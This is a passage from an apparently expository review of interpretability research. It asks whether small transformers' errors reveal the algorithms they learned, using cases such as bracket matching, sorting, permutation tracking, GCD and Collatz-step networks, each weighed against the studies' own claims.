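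A simpler rule would fit, though. The network could add 1 correctly but always write as many digits as the input has, beginning with a 1. It would then be right on all other inputs and would answer 100 to 111 + 1. This rule even predicts what the wrong answer will be, which the recovered algorithm does not. But the researchers learned by interfering with the answer that the network relies more on the position of digits than on the digits themselves, and the simpler rule gives no reason to expect that.

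The order of the digits also affected the algorithm. Networks trained to write the units first wrote 0s until they had written a 1, and then copied the remaining digits. To check this, the researchers changed one of the 0s in a partial answer to a 1. In 93% of cases, the network immediately switched to copying and made no mistakes.

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, found that failures were concentrated in numbers ending in nearly the longest possible run of 1s. They argue that nobody can identify the failing inputs beforehand without understanding the learned algorithm. That seems too strong, because anyone could find this pattern by sorting the network's answers by the length of that run. Adding more copies of the difficult inputs to the training data helped considerably and barely affected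 the other inputs, so these networks, unlike the one-layer adder, had room to learn the cases they were failing.

Changing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights, changed what the networks learned. At the higher rate, one attention head came to focus on where the final run begins, but no such head appeared at a lower rate. The network trained at the lower rate also responded less reliably when the researchers moved the position signals in long numbers. When they trained only on numbers ending in short runs of 1s, the lower-rate network's accuracy on new numbers fell more steeply, although it was still almost perfect on the training data.

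In 2023, the researchers concluded that the networks appeared to learn different algorithms at different learning rates. In 2024, they made the more cautious claim that the learning rate affects how precisely a network carries out the algorithm. The evidence fits the cautious claim better, because it comes partly from attention patterns, which the researchers themselves regard as only correlational. The errors would not show which claim is right either, because a network that follows the shortcut unreliably and a network with a different algorithm could both fail more often on long numbers.

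## Bracket matching, sorting and permutation tracking

Errors are most useful for choosing between algorithms when researchers can write inputs for which the algorithms must give different outputs. Such inputs are easy to write for bracket matching.

### Two conditions for a balanced string

A string of round brackets is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The strings `(())` and `()()` are balanced. The string `)(` has equal numbers but breaks the second condition at its first bracket. The string `())(()` also has equal numbers, but its first three brackets are one opening and two closing.

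A network that only checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets would still do fairly well. Among random strings of 40 brackets, about one in eight passes this check, and only one in 21 of those is balanced. The network would therefore wrongly accept about 12% of random strings, but it would never reject a balanced one. If it also checked that the first bracket was an opening one, it would wrongly accept about 6%.

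| String (all unbalanced) | Counting only | Counting and checking the first bracket | Checking the first bracket only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `((()` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `)(` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `())(()` | accepts | accepts | accepts |

If a network accepts `)(` but rejects `((()`, it probably counts brackets and ignores their order. Accepting `())(()` is weaker evidence of this because all three faulty rules accept it. Rejecting `)(` doesn't show that the network checks the order throughout the string, because it could reject that string by checking only the first bracket.

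### A network that checks both conditions

In 2022, researchers described a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It gets 99.99% of random strings right and gives its answer at the start of the string. By their account, it works from right to left, computing for each position the share of opening brackets from there to the end. In a balanced string, this share is exactly one half for the whole string and never more than one half for any shorter stretch that runs to the end. The string `())(()` fails because its last three brackets, `(()`, have a share of two thirds.

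One head in the first layer computes the shares, and later parts of the network turn them into passes and fails. Two more heads detect whether the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another detects whether the share in any stretch exceeded one half. The two heads that test for equal numbers also check that the string starts with an opening bracket. A correct algorithm doesn't need this check, because a string that starts with a closing bracket always fails one of the other two.

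The researchers tested their account with causal scrubbing. They replaced each part's activity with its activity on another input that, according to the account, should give the same result at that point. They scored the outcome on a scale from 0%, the network's performance after shuffling the correct answers, to 100%, its normal performance. An account without the first-bracket check scored 88%, and adding the check raised it to 93%. When they also specified how the parts compute their results, the score fell to 72%.

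The 72% makes the detailed account look better than it is. One of the researchers later pointed out that the altered network's loss in this test, 1.22, was worse than the 0.57 a model would get by always giving a 26% chance that the string was balanced, which was the true proportion of balanced strings. The altered network was right 82% of the time, but very confident when it was wrong.

They did not use the algorithm to construct strings that the network would get wrong, although they suggested that a closer description of the first head's attention could help predict such strings. The algorithm can still be used to choose strings to test, such as two strings of 40 brackets. One is `())(` followed by 18 copies of `()`, and the other is 18 copies of `()` followed by `)(()`. Both have as many opening brackets as closing ones, and in both, reading from the left, the closing brackets outnumber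 the opening ones by one at a single point. In the first string, the stretch that should fail has 19 opening brackets out of 37, a share of 0.514. In the second, it has two out of three, or 0.667. If the network computes these shares slightly inaccurately, it should be more likely to accept the first string. A network that worked from left to right should be more likely to accept the second.

An observer could therefore use the errors, but not the correct answers, to infer the direction in which the network works. But the prediction is uncertain because the first head also gives some attention to the brackets on its left, which weakens the signal near the right-hand end.

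This stray attention is also a flaw that causes no errors. In `)))))(`, the last bracket is an opening one, so the share there should be 1 and the string should fail the order check. If the head gave 60% of its attention to the five closing brackets on the left, the share would be 0.4 and the string would pass. The network would still reject the string because its numbers of opening and closing brackets are unequal. The researchers proved that when those numbers are equal, the stray attention they measured never moves a share across one half, so it can change the result of the order check only on strings that the network rejects anyway.

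This network checks order as well as counting, but its order check would have missed the small excess in the string that begins `())(`. Accepting that string therefore doesn't show that the network only counts. A string with a larger excess is a better test, such as `())))(((()`, in which open brackets make up 0.8 of the last five. A counter would accept it, but a network with an inaccurate order check should usually reject it.

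### Networks trained on ambiguous strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a million bracket strings. Half of the strings were balanced, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly either by counting the brackets or by checking their order. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type, so their accuracy gave almost no evidence about which rule each one used.

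The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as `())(()`. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them, as a counter would, and another rejected most of them. One-layer networks never learned to check the order. Networks with two or three layers learned either to count or to check the order, depending partly on their random starting weights. *Patterning* (2026) reuses 30 of these networks and measures which algorithm each one learned by its answers to such strings.

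This distinguishes between two candidate algorithms, but a third group of networks matched neither. These networks, which had one layer and were trained without weight decay, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. If all misordered strings of 20 brackets were equally likely, this rule would get 55% of them right. An observer who saw only that score would probably mistake the rule for guessing.

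Li and colleagues point out that these networks can't be using the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because they would then accept half of the unbalanced ones. They suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. As evidence, they note that the group disappears with weight decay, which tends to remove leftover circuits. Networks that end up counting also often match the first-bracket rule's accuracy at some stage of training.

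A simpler explanation for the same answers is that the network always requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and an opening first bracket. It would then reject every string with unequal numbers, and its answer on the other strings would depend only on the first bracket. It would never have to switch rules or suppress anything, and the three-layer network described earlier has heads that perform this combined check. Weight decay could also remove the first-bracket check, since a counter doesn't need it to fit the training strings. The two explanations predict the same answers on both types of string, so researchers would have to examine the networks' internals to choose between them.

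Li and colleagues also tried to predict each network's rule without using its answers to the misordered strings. On familiar strings, some attention heads separate the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the rest by attending more to one group than the other. Networks with such heads usually followed the order rule on the misordered strings.

However, the heads did not always help. The researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly and tested the networks again. Networks whose heads had consistently attended to the violations accepted more misordered strings. Networks with a more common type of head, which attends to the violations only when the last bracket is itself a violation, accepted fewer. Those heads were a sign that a network had the order rule, but they interfered with it. If such a network accepts `())(()`, an observer might conclude that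 it only counts brackets, even though it has the order rule and the heads are interfering with it.

### Choosing the right closing bracket

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict in language models that write code. The models have between 124 million and 7 billion weights, but they still make mistakes when closing brackets. Many components each contribute a prediction of the next bracket. Some are reliable on a wide range of inputs, while others promote wrong answers, and a model makes an error when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. The paper introduced a way to steer the models' internal activity, which raised the accuracy of some from 0% to around 100%. These models had a working method for matching brackets that other components were overriding, though most people would take a score of 0% as a sign that they had none.

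Matching is harder when there are several types of bracket, because the network has to know which type to close next. The textbook method keeps a *stack*, a list of the brackets that are still open, and always closes the most recent one. In 2023, researchers trained several two-layer transformers on strings with limited nesting. All of them reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention typically did not pick out the last unmatched opening bracket, as a stack would and as other researchers had expected. The attention patterns also differed from one network to the next. Li and colleagues cite a proof from the same work that a transformer can balance brackets even if its attention is uniform. Neither high accuracy nor a stack-like attention pattern therefore shows that a network uses a stack.

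The mistakes of such networks might help narrow down which algorithm they use, but researchers would have to record them in enough detail. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) classifies 225 mistakes by a language model trained on nested brackets. In 222 cases the model wrote the wrong closing bracket, and in three it ended the string too early. A stack that sometimes lost its latest entry would produce mistakes like these, but so would most other methods, because the task allows few kinds of mistake. The sample is also unusual because all 225 mistakes came from runs in which the model had used up its limited number of chances to go back and try again.

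It would be more useful to know which opening bracket each wrong closing bracket would have matched. After `({`, the correct closing bracket is `}`, and a network that wrote `)` would seem to have matched the outer bracket instead. After `({}`, the correct one is `)`, and writing `}` would suggest that the network found the most recent curly bracket but did not track that it was already closed. Classifying the 222 mistakes this way could distinguish a faulty stack from a method that relies on the most recent bracket of each type.

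### Sorting by shape, colour and texture

No study appears to have tested whether someone could work out a sorting network's algorithm from its errors. But researchers have described how some small sorting networks work and measured where their performance drops, so we can ask what an observer might infer from those drops.

Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained transformers to sort items by shape, then by colour, then by texture, with five possible values for each. Their two-layer network has one attention head per layer. As it writes the sorted list, the first head mainly attends to the unsorted items that have the same shape as the latest item. The second head attends almost entirely to the item that should come next. This evidence comes from attention patterns rather than interventions.

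The researchers trained the network on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested it on lists of up to 50. The proportion of lists it sorted perfectly fell with length, but most of the long lists had at most 5% of their items wrong. Any sorting method could show this pattern. For example, a network that got each item wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, would sort 78% of 25-item lists perfectly but only 61% of 50-item lists, and 99% of the 50-item lists would have at most two mistakes.

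One-layer networks failed in the middle of the list. Li and McClelland suggest that they had learned links between items and positions, since the lowest item in the order always comes first and the highest always comes last. However, a network that compared items inaccurately might also do best at the ends, where an item has close neighbors in the order on only one side. The one-layer networks' attention showed no consistent structure that would support either explanation.

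The two-layer mechanism suggests a more distinctive error. Towards the end of each shape group, the network attends increasingly to the end-of-list marker. If it stops too early, it should tend to do so just after finishing a shape, for example between the last circle and the first square. A method that ranked all the items at once would not be expected to show this pattern. Li and McClelland found that the network predicted the end of the list very accurately, so an observer would need many lists to see these errors.

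### Sorting by finding the next larger number

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studied a simpler network, with one layer and two attention heads, that sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. After writing a number, the network attends to the next larger number in the list and copies it. After writing 10 in a list that also contains 12 and 15, for example, it attends more to 12 than to 15. Attention generally declines as the numerical gap grows. The two heads divide the numbers between them, each copying only some ranges.

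The network had most trouble with large gaps between numbers, although this mechanism seems to imply that it should have trouble with numbers that are close together, because they receive similar amounts of attention. Urdshals and Urdshals grouped the possible steps from one number to the next into regions by which head handled them. In the common regions, which cover about 99% of steps, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.04. In three rare regions, where the next number is far away, it was between 0.30 and 0.62. These three regions account for less than 1% of steps but about 13% of the total loss.

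Large gaps are rare because ten numbers fill much of the range from 0 to 50. Only about one step in 290 has a gap of more than 20. Training therefore did little to teach the network to handle large gaps, and in one of the rare regions its attention increased with distance instead of decreasing. A network with this fault might go from 5 straight to 44 when it should have written 38 first. Such errors reflect how rarely the network saw large gaps in training, but an observer might think that it searches upwards one number at a time and loses its place on long searches. A network with another sorting method could have the same weakness if trained the same way.

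The network's design came from a 2023 online puzzle, whose solvers found that when three numbers are close together, the network often attends more to the third than to the second. It still correctly writes the second, because attending to a number also raises the scores of numbers slightly below it and lowers those of numbers slightly above it. Someone who knew only that the network attends to a number and copies it would therefore predict errors that don't happen.

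How steeply the attention declines also depends on the training data. Urdshals and Urdshals trained networks on lists with different average gaps and found that the steepness was roughly inversely proportional to the average gap. Networks can therefore learn to separate close numbers if they see enough of them, so trouble with close numbers would again be evidence about training as much as about the algorithm.

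Repeated numbers could be a better test. The network's mechanism looks for a number larger than the latest one, so given the list 8, 3, 5, 5, it should write 3, 5 and 8, and leave out the second 5. The compiled sorting program described earlier would instead send both 5s to the third position and leave the second position empty. A method that counts how often each number occurs would sort the list correctly. But a network that recorded which numbers were present, and then listed them in order, would also write 5 only once. And the trained network might not follow its usual mechanism on repeated numbers, since it never saw any in training.

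An observer could also test the network by writing part of its answer. Suppose the list contains 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the observer makes the answer begin with 3 and then 8. A network that looks for the next larger number should continue with 12 and never return to 5. A network that works out which number belongs in each position should write 8 again, because 8 belongs in third place. Researchers similarly changed the partial answers of the networks that add 1 to binary numbers. The test needs no access to the network's internals.

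Neither test would show how the heads divide the work. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network on lists with smaller gaps, one head learned to copy all the numbers and the other learned to lower the numbers' scores slightly. Replacing the second head's output with its average did not change accuracy and raised the loss only a little.

### Tracking shuffled objects

In permutation tracking, a network reads a series of reorderings of a few objects and reports the order after each one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on series of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. They found two mechanisms, which differ in how they handle *parity*, or whether an order takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach.

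The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring reorderings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, like the tree of XOR steps described earlier. Each layer doubles the length of the combined stretches, so seven layers are enough for 100 reorderings. The *parity-associative algorithm* finds the parity of the final order in its early layers by counting how many reorderings are odd. With three objects, this reduces the six possible orders to three. It then finds which of these is correct by combining stretches, as the associative algorithm does.

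The first two rows of the table are tests for which the researchers predicted what each algorithm would look like before they examined the networks. The other three rows are patterns they found during the examination.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Copying activity from the start of one series into a run on another | Later layers ignore ever longer opening stretches | The same, plus a middle region where copying restores only part of the answer |
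| Reading the parity from internal activity | Possible only in the last layer, or not at all | Possible from early layers |
| Attention heads that favour odd reorderings | None | At least two in the first few layers |
| Answers on longer series | Parity and order start to fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer |
| Answers during training | Parity and order improve together | Parity improves first |

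The internal tests agreed. The networks whose activity could be read as associative were the same ones that behaved that way when the researchers copied activity between runs. The researchers warn that a network using a given algorithm would have to show these patterns, but that showing them does not prove the network uses that algorithm.

The last two rows of the table can be checked using only the network's answers. Both types of network got almost everything right up to a certain length, usually close to the length of the training series, and then failed abruptly. The failure length is therefore mostly evidence about training, but the answers just beyond it are more useful for identifying the algorithm. Suppose the objects are A, B and C and the correct final order is ACB. The other orders with the same parity are BAC and CBA. A parity-associative network that can still track parity but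 can no longer track the order should answer BAC or CBA, and almost never ABC, BCA or CAB.

If wrong answers were random, only two in five would have the correct parity, and six wrong answers would all have it about 0.4% of the time. An observer who knew the two candidate algorithms could therefore tell them apart from a handful of errors. The researchers also used this kind of evidence in their later experiments, classifying networks by how parity and order accuracy changed with length after 10,000 training steps instead of waiting for the internal patterns to develop fully.

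An observer who didn't know about parity could misread the errors with three objects. Moving the first object of ACB to the end gives CBA, and doing it again gives BAC. The observer might therefore conclude that the network arranges the objects in a ring and stores their direction but loses the starting point. With three objects, the two explanations predict the same errors. With five, the predictions differ, because 59 wrong orders have the correct parity and only four of them are rotations of the correct order.

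The errors also don't show how the network works out the rest of the order after finding the parity. To find out, Li, Guo and Andreas had to copy activity between series whose final orders had the same parity, so that only the rest of the answer differed. The result matched the pattern for the associative algorithm. Applying one reordering per layer can be ruled out without this test, because it would take 100 layers and the main networks had 12.

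Errors during training revealed more about the algorithm here than in modular addition, where networks built the general algorithm long before their errors disappeared. Networks that ended up with the parity-associative algorithm learned to get the parity right over all 100 reorderings before they learned the order. Most of their early wrong answers would therefore have had the correct parity, and the researchers could identify the final mechanism from this pattern early in training.

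The test has to use series that are long enough, though. In one experiment, the researchers trained five networks on progressively longer series. After training on 25 reorderings, all five got both the parity and the order right at that length, so their answers did not distinguish them. The difference appeared only at 50 reorderings, where the two associative networks still answered correctly and the three parity-associative ones did not.

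## Algorithms inferred from outputs alone: common divisors and Collatz steps

The researchers who studied shuffled objects knew which algorithms to look for. François Charton, a mathematician and AI researcher, instead trained networks on arithmetic and then looked for a rule that would reproduce all their answers, including the wrong ones. This is the closest published work to blind recovery, although Charton used number theory to decide how to sort the answers.

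### Three rules for common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million. Each network reads the two numbers as digits in some base and writes the answer in the same base. The base-10 network got 84.7% of random pairs right.

That score makes the network look better than it is, because 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1 and only about 0.3% have a GCD of 15. Charton therefore built another test set, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and tabulated the answers by the correct GCD. The base-10 network got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right. But its wrong answers were so regular that three rules described them:

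1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, each is a number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} times a number from {1, 5, 25}.
3. For any other GCD, the network answers with the largest number on this list that divides it.

For example, 615,345 is 15 × 41,023 and 615,360 is 15 × 41,024, so their GCD is 15. The only numbers on the list that divide 15 are 1 and 5, so under the rules the network should answer 5. In Charton's test, it answered 5 for essentially every pair with a GCD of 15. A base-2 network answered 1 for such pairs, because its list contains only powers of 2.

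The rules also predict the scores. Two random numbers have a GCD of *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²). Summing these probabilities over the base-10 list gives 84.3%, compared with a measured 84.7%. For base 15, the sum is 71.2%, compared with a measured 71.7%. Charton's appendix predicts 88.6% and 80.3%, but its formula for bases with several prime factors is wrong, so the rules fit better than the appendix suggests.

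### What the rules leave open

Charton concludes that the networks do not use Euclid's algorithm, and their errors support this. Euclid's algorithm works on the numbers themselves, so a flaw in it should not depend on the base the numbers are written in. These networks get different GCDs wrong in different bases, which suggests that they use patterns in the digits. In base 10, for example, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but testing for 3 requires all the digits.

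The errors reveal less about how the network uses those patterns. It could test every number on the list and choose the largest that divides both inputs. Or it could find the highest power of 2 (up to 16) and the highest power of 5 (up to 25) that divide both, and multiply them. The list contains every product of these powers, so the two procedures, like the chain and the tree of XOR steps, always give the same answer, even on the pairs they get wrong.

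The order in which a network learns provides some evidence of its algorithm. The base-30 network learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 at about the same time, and later learned 8, 24, 40 and 72 together. We wouldn't expect these groups if the network had an unrelated test for each number, so it probably learned one test for 25 and one for 8 and combined them with tests it already had.

The divisors a network learns can also suggest what kind of test it uses. When Charton made large GCDs more common in training, the base-30 network learned 29 and 31 but not 7. Both 29 and 31 have simple tests in base 30, although Charton calls the result counter-intuitive. A number is divisible by 29 if the sum of its base-30 digits is, and by 31 if the alternating sum of those digits is, like the tests for 9 and 11 in base 10. The network may therefore have learned to add up digits, though nobody has looked for such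 sums inside it.

### The same groups with different answers

Charton's later experiments show that the third rule comes from the training data, even though it sounds like an algorithmic step in which the network compares the divisors it has found and picks the largest.

Charton trained a base-10 network on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. After 266 epochs, it answered 1 for all pairs whose GCD was not divisible by 2 or 5, such as pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9. One epoch later, it answered 19 for some of these pairs and 11 for others, and after another epoch it answered 73 for all of them. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. But it still grouped the same pairs together, and its answer was always one of the GCDs in the group.

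In the original data, the smallest GCD in each group was also the most common, so it was the best guess. When all GCDs were equally common, no guess was better than any other, and the network's answer for each group drifted. The network seems to sort pairs into groups and attach an answer to each group, without comparing divisors. Counting errors would suggest that the network had lost almost everything it had learned, even though it still grouped the pairs in nearly the same way.

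The rules failed completely for a base-1000 network trained in this way. By epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. By epoch 740, it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right. The outputs could therefore be described briefly while the network got few GCDs right, but not while it was learning most of them.

### The two loops of a long Collatz step

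Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used the same approach on a harder problem. In a Collatz sequence, an odd *n* is followed by (3*n* + 1)/2 and an even *n* by *n*/2. A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number and has two loops. The climbing loop applies (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the halving loop then divides by 2 until the result is odd. Starting from 11, the climbing loop gives 17 and then 26, and the halving loop gives 13.

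Each climb multiplies *n* + 1 by 3/2, so after *u* climbs and *h* halvings the result is

((3/2)^*u* · (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*h*.

The difficulty is that *u* and *h* depend on *n*. The number of climbs is the number of 1s at the end of *n* in binary. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so it has two climbs. Charton and Narayanan proved that the binary ending also determines the number of halvings, and that a random odd number has a given *u* and *h* with probability 1/2^(*u*+*h*).

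They trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Many networks with unrelated bases had almost the same accuracy. The base-15 and base-17 networks both got about 81% right, and on 98% of a shared set of 100,000 numbers they were either both right or both wrong.

This suggested that the networks had learned the same kinds of input. Charton and Narayanan then sorted the test numbers by their remainder after division by powers of 2, and found that each network was nearly always right on some remainders and nearly always wrong on the rest. The table shows the results for the base-11 network, with the loop lengths that best match its answers in the last column.

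| Remainder modulo 16 | Binary ending | Correct climbs, halvings | Accuracy | Answers as if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 001 | 1, 1 | 99.9% | 1, 1 |
| 11 | 1011 | 2, 1 | 96.6% | 2, 1 |
| 13 | 1101 | 1, 2 | below 0.1% | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1, 3 or more | below 0.1% | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0011 | 2, 2 or more | below 0.1% | 2, 1 |
| 7 | 0111 | 3, 1 or more | 0.9% | roughly 2, 1 |
| 15 | 1111 | 4 or more, 1 or more | below 0.1% | roughly 2, 1 |

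The eight odd remainders are equally common, so getting three of them right would give 37.5% accuracy, close to the network's score of about 37%. Networks in every base learned the classes in the same order, starting with those with the shortest loops.

### What the wrong answers show

A long step always ends on an odd number, yet 88% of the base-27 network's wrong answers were even. Random guessing would have made about half of them even, so Charton and Narayanan suspected a systematic mistake. They divided each wrong answer by the correct one and found that, in networks with odd bases, the ratio was exactly a power of 2 in about 70% of errors.

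This happens if a network stops halving too early. For 37, the correct sequence is one climb to 56 and then three halvings, to 28, 14 and 7. The base-11 network has learned only one halving, so it should answer 28, which is four times too large. In other errors, the ratio was close to 2/3 or 4/9, or to one of these times a power of 2, which indicates one or two missing climbs.

Charton and Narayanan combined these observations into a general rule. If a network has learned the number of climbs but not the number of halvings, it uses the most halvings it has learned for that number of climbs. If it has not learned the number of climbs, it uses the most climbs it has learned, followed by one halving. They report that this rule accounts for over 99% of answers when the network has learned the number of climbs, and for 85% to 95% when it has not.

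The errors also help to choose between two versions of the algorithm that Charton and Narayanan describe. One works out the loop lengths in advance from the binary ending, and the other checks after each operation whether the number is odd or even. A network that made these checks would not stop at 28, because 28 is even and needs another halving. The errors are therefore evidence against the second version, although both versions give the same correct answers.

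### Whether this is a full account

According to the abstract, these observations give a "full account" of the algorithms the networks learned, and in over 90% of failures a network does the correct calculation with the wrong loop lengths. The paper's results are more limited than these claims, even as a description of outputs.

The most accurate networks fail differently. The base-24 network made 243 errors on 100,000 numbers, and 84% of its wrong answers were within 1% of the correct one. Wrong loop lengths can't explain these near misses, because one missing halving doubles the answer, and no combination of mistakes in the two loops brings a large answer within 1% of the correct value. In one case the network got the first five and last three digits right and two in the middle wrong. It seems to have used the right loop lengths and made an arithmetic mistake.

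In even bases, few errors match the rule exactly. The base-26 network made 10,675 errors, of which 328 were an exact power of 2 times the correct answer and 6,004 were close to such a multiple but not equal to it. These networks had learned that answers are odd, so they wrote an odd number near the even number that the rule predicts.

The rule can't give an exact answer when the network uses too few climbs. For example, 23 needs three climbs, but the base-11 network should make only two, to 35 and 53, and then halve 53 to get 26.5. Every number that needs more climbs than the network has learned gives a fraction in this way, because stopping early always leaves an odd number. The network has to write a whole number, and the rule doesn't determine which one.

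These gaps are small compared with what the rule gets right. A larger problem is that even a rule that predicted every output would not show that the network computes in those steps. The networks may not run loops. A network could instead recognise which class a number belongs to and apply that class's formula in one go. For example, the long step is (3*n* + 1)/4 with one climb and one halving, and (9*n* + 5)/8 with two climbs and one halving. The networks have only five layers and the best ones handle nine climbs, so they can't be doing one climb per layer.

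The wrong loop lengths may also come from guessing the more common case rather than from miscounting. Before a network has learned to separate two classes, its best guess is the answer for the more common one, and shorter loops are always more common. Guessing this way would produce the same errors as using the longest loops learned so far. The common-divisor networks also answered with the most common member of a group, so the same behavior could explain both sets of errors.

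Charton and Narayanan tested whether the networks find the binary ending by converting the whole number to binary. They trained networks to convert between bases, and only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy. All 8 converted between closely related bases, such as 4 and 8. This makes full conversion unlikely but does not exclude a simpler method, because the base-11 network needs only the remainder modulo 16. It could get this by multiplying the digits, from right to left, by 1, 11, 9 and 3 in a repeating cycle, and adding the results modulo 16. How networks with odd bases find the binary ending "remains a mystery", according to the paper.

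Another experiment is hard to reconcile with a network that first finds the loop lengths and then does the arithmetic. Charton and Narayanan trained networks to output only *u* and *h*. This should have been easier, but networks with odd bases always answered 1 and 1, which is right 25% of the time. Networks trained on the whole step in the same bases scored up to 89%. The researchers think training gets stuck on 1 and 1 because that answer gets at least one of the two numbers right 75% of the time. Their explanation is plausible, so the result does not rule out that the networks trained on the whole step compute the loop lengths.

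"Full account" is therefore too strong, because the study gives a very good forward rule for the outputs of most of these networks but found it without examining their internals. In *Mathematical Discovery*, an undated set of slides about the same work, Charton says that the researchers worked out the algorithm, but also asks of the network's internal representation, "Can we probe it?"

### Looking inside networks that learn Collatz steps

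No published study appears to have examined the internals of the common-divisor or long-step networks. In the closest study, *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained new networks on a simpler task, a single Collatz step that turns *n* into *n*/2 or 3*n* + 1. The networks have an encoder that reads the number and a decoder that writes the answer.

In base 8, after 2,000 training steps, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's activity whether the number was odd or even with 99.7% accuracy, but the network got only 38% of its answers right. The network's accuracy did not jump until about step 44,000. The encoder may have learned the binary ending early, with the decoder slow to use it.

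But Gomezjurado found that the classifiers also recovered the remainder modulo 16 perfectly from an untrained encoder with random weights and from the digits themselves. In base 8, the last digit determines the remainder modulo 8, and one more bit from the next digit determines it modulo 16, so the classifiers' success was not evidence that the network had learned anything. The classifiers predicted the leading digit of the answer more accurately from the trained encoder (99.5%) than from the random one (85.2%).

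The network did use this information for a while. Removing the direction in the encoder's activity that separates odd from even numbers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points at step 18,000, but by only 0.3 points at step 22,000. By then, the network either relied on the information less or had found another way to get it.

An odd base would be a better test for the long-step networks. Whether a base-11 number is odd depends on all of its digits, so a simple classifier could not read this from the digits alone. If the classifier could read the remainder modulo 16 from the trained encoder but not from a random one, the network must have learned to compute it. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) offers a more direct method, which searches for the part of a network that computes a proposed intermediate quantity. The paper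 tests the method on networks trained on simple arithmetic, and it could also be used to look for the loop lengths.

### Testing a formula's intermediate steps

*Represented Is Not Computed*, the May 2026 study of digit extraction mentioned earlier, reports a causal test of a proposed algorithm. Its networks receive a number *N* below 1,000, a base *B* and a position *D*, and write the digit at that position. For 255 in base 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. The textbook formula is

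digit = ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A network that follows it would compute the power *B*^*D*, divide, round down and take the remainder.

The three trained networks answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average, and two made no mistakes on the test set, so their errors could provide almost no evidence about whether they used the formula. Their internal activity seemed to confirm that they did. At the place where the network reads *D*, linear readouts recovered *B*^*D* almost perfectly and *N*/*B*^*D* nearly as well.

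The researchers then used activation patching, running a network on one problem but replacing what its output positions read from the *D* position with what they read there on another problem. If the *D* position were passing on *N*/*B*^*D*, swapping in a problem with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer, but it never did. Swapping in a problem with a different *D* produced that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore using only *D* from that position, even though the quotient was also readable there.

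A search for the connections the network needs found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D*, which meet only where the network produces its answer. Keeping about a fifth of the possible connections preserved 93.4% accuracy. The researchers did not work out how the network combines the three inputs at that point, so it might still compute something like the formula there. They showed only that the network does not compute the formula in the place and order the readouts suggested.

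A similar experiment could test whether a Collatz network stores the loop lengths separately from the number. The base-27 network handles one climb with up to three halvings, so it should turn 37 into 7, which takes one climb and three halvings. Turning 33 into 25 takes one climb and one halving. Researchers could run the network on 33, copy the activity they think carries the loop lengths, and insert it into a run on 37. If they are right, the network should answer 28, which is the result of applying one climb and one halving to 37. If it answers 25, the copied activity carries more than the loop lengths. Outputs from ordinary runs can't distinguish these cases, because those runs never combine one number with another number's loop lengths.

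### A hidden rule for labelling images

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper set a puzzle whose aim was to recover a rule rather than explain errors. Casper trained a small network to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes, using labels from a secret rule, and published the network. It agreed with the rule on about 96% of test images.

Solvers could run the network on any image, but without the correct labels they could not tell which answers were mistakes, so they could not use errors to diagnose the network. The answers still showed roughly where the boundary between the classes lay, and Casper also gave a picture as a hint.

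Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule, which depends on whether an image is more similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to that picture's negative. They studied the network's internal activity as well as its answers, and intervened on that activity to check that the network relies on this comparison. Casper confirmed the rule. The network's answers differ from the rule's on about 4% of images, so its procedure must differ from the rule somewhere.

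## Errors after deliberate damage

Researchers can get errors from a network that rarely makes any by breaking part of it, as circle isolation did with the modular-addition networks. Neuropsychologists have long inferred how a healthy mind works from the mistakes people make after brain injuries. A few researchers have tried the same kind of inference on systems whose design they knew.

### One fault with several kinds of error

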